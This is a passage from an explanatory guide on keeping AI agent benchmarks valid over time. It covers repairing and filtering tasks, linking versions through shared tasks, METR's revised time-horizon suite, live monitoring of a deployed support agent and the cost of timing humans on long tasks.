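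- *Reuse:* The third changes after corrections that should not affect scores, such as edits to the documentation. Old results remain valid.

Regrading takes far less compute than rerunning the agents, but it is possible only if the evaluator saved the files and databases the agents left behind. A transcript alone may not be enough to reconstruct them.

### Repair, filter, refresh, hide or start again

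Terminal-Bench's developers mainly repair and replace tasks. Other benchmarks have taken different approaches, which affect old scores in different ways:

| Strategy | What it helps with | What happens to old scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair tasks in place | Broken tasks and drift | Evaluators have to rerun or regrade the repaired tasks |
| Filter to a verified subset | Broken tasks | Anyone with the results for each task can recalculate them |
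| Add fresh tasks continually | Contamination and saturation | They are comparable only on shared tasks, or if new batches are equally hard |
| Keep tasks private | Contamination | They remain comparable if the owner tests every agent in the same way |
| Start again | All of these, for a while | Comparison with them ends |

Filtering takes the least work because it requires no new trials. SWE-bench Verified and Princeton's cleaned-up airline tasks from τ-bench are both filtered subsets. But filtering also discards what the broken tasks were supposed to test, and repair can recover it. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19 were hard, so deleting all 28 would have made the benchmark much easier and quicker to saturate. Repair takes more judgment, and a careless fix can introduce a new fault or make a task easier.

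Evaluators can also filter the same suite differently. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that do not run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and the actual effect is probably much smaller because agents elsewhere have solved at least 11 of the 16.

Fresh tasks are the best protection against contamination, so LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, continually adds new ones. Buchanan and colleagues point out that adding tasks doesn't fix older ones that break after release. It can also be hard to tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder batch. Keeping tasks private slows contamination too, but private tasks still drift and saturate, and outsiders can't help find their faults.

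A new benchmark has its own defects, as OpenAI found when it replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench's developers used to treat each major version as a sequel. They now think it is better to continually update, prune and add tasks, because building a benchmark from scratch is so hard. These cases support continual revision as the default. Starting again makes more sense when the old tasks no longer represent the work that people want to measure, as Qodo found with its one-shot tests.

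### Linking one version to the next

Gradual replacement leaves some tasks in common between versions, which makes it possible to compare agents that never took the same full suite. Suppose a new version keeps 60 of 100 tasks and replaces the other 40 with harder ones:

| | Passed, of the 60 shared tasks | Passed, of the other 40 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's agent on the old version | 48 | 22 | 70% |
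| This year's agent on the new version | 54 | 8 | 62% |

The total scores suggest a decline. On the shared tasks, however, the newer agent passed 90% and the older one 80%.

Shared tasks allow a fair comparison between two versions of a suite only if their instructions, resources and graders are the same in both. The tasks must also be hard enough to show differences between agents. Newer models are more likely to have seen these tasks in training because they are the oldest in the suite, so the comparison may exaggerate progress.

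Evaluators can instead run older agents on the new version. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR revised the suite it uses to estimate time horizons. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer available or needed a different agent harness.

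The revision made progress appear faster. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that time horizons doubled every 165 days with the old suite and every 131 days with the new one. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A team can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what kinds of work its suite represents and in what proportions, then replacing each task with a similar one.

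METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems to check how much the software had affected the comparison. It found that the software accounted for only a small part of the change. Epoch AI states in a public log whether each change to its SWE-bench Verified setup should affect scores. After a major upgrade in February 2026, it retested key models, and it now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

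### Looking after a private suite

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work of maintaining its suites. It worked best when dedicated evaluation teams maintained the shared infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations. Anthropic recommends that product teams treat this work as routine, like maintaining software tests. At the airline, an engineer might maintain the evaluation harness, and the customer-support manager might decide which refunds should pass.

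After launch, the team can keep turning failures in the live product into new tasks. Before adding a task to a suite, the team should remove the customer's personal details and run the task on the version of the agent that failed. If that version now passes every time, the task probably lacks whatever caused the original failure. The task belongs in the capability suite until the team has fixed the problem, and in the regression suite afterwards. Like the original tasks, it needs a counterpart in which the opposite behaviour is correct.

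*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript evaluates its video-editing agent. The system replays real users' projects and reports quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change. The team also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to help decide what to work on next.

Live monitoring can reveal changes that a fixed suite will miss. Suppose half of the tasks in the airline's suite are new bookings, which its agent handles correctly 95% of the time, and half are changes to existing bookings, which it handles correctly 70% of the time. The agent scores 82.5% on the suite. If a storm season raises the share of changes to 80% of real requests, the agent will handle only 75% of those requests correctly. Its score on the suite will stay the same because the suite still has the old mix of tasks. The team can detect this by regularly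 comparing the mix of tasks in the suite with the mix of real requests.

Monitoring finds failures only after customers have encountered them, and there is usually no reference answer for grading a live conversation. For an important change, the team can run an A/B test, giving some customers the new agent and others the old one. This measures real results, such as whether customers had to call back, but it can take days or weeks and only covers changes the team is willing to release. Anthropic suggests running the suite before every release, monitoring afterwards, and reading a sample of transcripts each week.

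### When tasks take people days

This problem is hardest for METR, because it tries to measure the most capable models on long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, the length of task that the best models pass half the time will quadruple in about seven months.

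Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. METR has often had to use estimates instead of timing people. In its January 2026 suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

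These gaps affect the time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend itself, and the available data could not rule this out.

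Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily after that. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

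Even a well-timed task may represent real work poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its tasks "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents scored substantially lower when METR's researchers judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic graders.

The November report therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but the results depend on the opinions of a few experts, and METR can run only as many trials as those experts have time to judge.

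On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, so comparison with humans is a poor way to measure further progress. Evaluators can still compare models with each other on tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a strong result on one such task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview with researchers at Anthropic. One task is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the other evidence came from the company that made the model.

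METR is also testing a way to measure how much a model helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. METR didn't have to decide in advance what counted as a pass or how long the task should take. However, each comparison needs new participants, and the pilot covered only one task.
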